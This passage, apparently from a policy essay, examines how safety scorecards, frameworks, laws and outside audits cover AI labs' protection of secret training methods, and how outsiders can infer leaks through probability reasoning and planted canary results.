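Broader scorecards are less useful for judging compartments. Stein-Perlman (2025) rated seven companies on many safety practices, with a single score for how well they were preparing to protect "model weights and code" from the strongest state attackers. Google DeepMind scored 5 percent, Anthropic 3 percent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek zero. The standard was extremely high and the ratings relied on public information, so a company that scored zero may still have had useful restrictions. Stein-Perlman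 stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes grades from seven reviewers for nine companies, based on public material and a company survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about protecting secrets, so a lab could improve its grade without restricting access to any repository. Ratings of secret protection are scarce partly because there is little research on it. Banerjee and Aarne call the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped."

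### What frameworks, laws and audits cover

Companies' safety frameworks focus mostly on weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight protection in 11 companies' policies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that when companies began saying in 2025 that their models might help extremists make biological weapons, they also said their security would stop extremists from stealing the weights. An extremist who stole a training recipe would still need a very expensive training run, so companies have little reason to mention recipes in a framework designed around this danger.

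The laws are harder to classify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It concludes that all three fully cover information security, a category in which it includes theft of weights and of sensitive research data. But the comparison treats the category as a whole, so it does not establish that a lab must protect an optimizer as carefully as its weights, or that it must have compartments at all.

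A regulator or investor should therefore not treat compliance with any of these rules as evidence that a lab practices need-to-know. They would learn more by asking the lab which assets its security commitments name and whether those commitments limit what its own employees can read.

Outside audits could show whether a lab's compartments work, but few look at internal access. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous outside checks based on deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and concentrated on what models could do. The European code also asks for outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes their task as assessing models for systemic risk and lists the model access and information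 they should receive, but it does not mention checking which employees can open the training code.

An audit of a lab's products can make the lab seem more secure than it is. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public service has strong logins and abuse monitoring, while its experiment tracker and internal repositories are less well protected. An auditor who examined only the service would correctly find it secure but miss the easiest way to steal a training recipe.

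One proposal describes four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system with limited inside information. At the second, they spend months and cover company practices more broadly. Only the top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and neither is feasible yet. This matters for compartments because a lab could leave its most sensitive project off the list it gives the auditor. For now, an auditor can partly guard against this by comparing the list with payroll, building access records and computing bills.

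*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Auditing who has access carries less of this risk than evaluating a model's design, because the auditor can count accounts, check when access was removed and watch a decoy test without learning what any compartment contains.

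After Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency, the agency required two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, monitored staff for unusual behavior and used independent audits to find broken security rules, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A lab would do better to follow this precedent before it has a major leak.

### Inferring leaks from outside

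A lab with no known thefts may be bad at finding them, as Google was in Linwei Ding's case. Brundage and colleagues say at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases that aren't public.

Suppose a lab with weak compartments has an 80 percent chance of suffering a theft within a few years, and a lab with strong ones has a 20 percent chance. If only one theft in ten ever becomes known, the weak lab will have a clean record 92 percent of the time and the strong lab 98 percent. Someone who first thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind should raise their estimate that it is strong only from 50 to about 52 percent after seeing a clean record.

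If nine thefts in ten became known, the same clean record would raise the chance to about 75 percent. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence when a lab has shown it can catch a test team. A lab that improves its monitoring may also report more leaks even as it becomes safer, and outsiders should be careful not to punish it for that.

The absence of a Chinese model resembling a lab's work doesn't show that the lab's secrets are safe. A thief may keep a stolen technique quiet, use it in a model that looks different, or lack the computing power to use it yet. Gladstone's founders told The Washington Times that a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no such model had appeared.

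The opposite mistake is to assume theft whenever a competitor releases something similar. Researchers at different labs read the same papers and work on the same problems, so they often find the same answers. If a lab has 20 secret techniques and a competitor has a 30 percent chance of discovering each one on its own within a year, the lab should expect about six matches without any leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and speed. Employees who change jobs also bring general skills, which they can usually use legally.

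Arbitrary details are much better evidence of a leak than a shared idea. Two labs might independently decide to update each attention head separately, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd function name or repeat the same harmless error in a comment. A lab can create such evidence by planting a false but plausible result in a compartment whose members know to ignore it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this kind of deliberate misinformation, known as a canary trap, at their fourth security level. If the false result turns up at a competitor, it almost certainly came from the lab, though investigators would still have to work out who took it.
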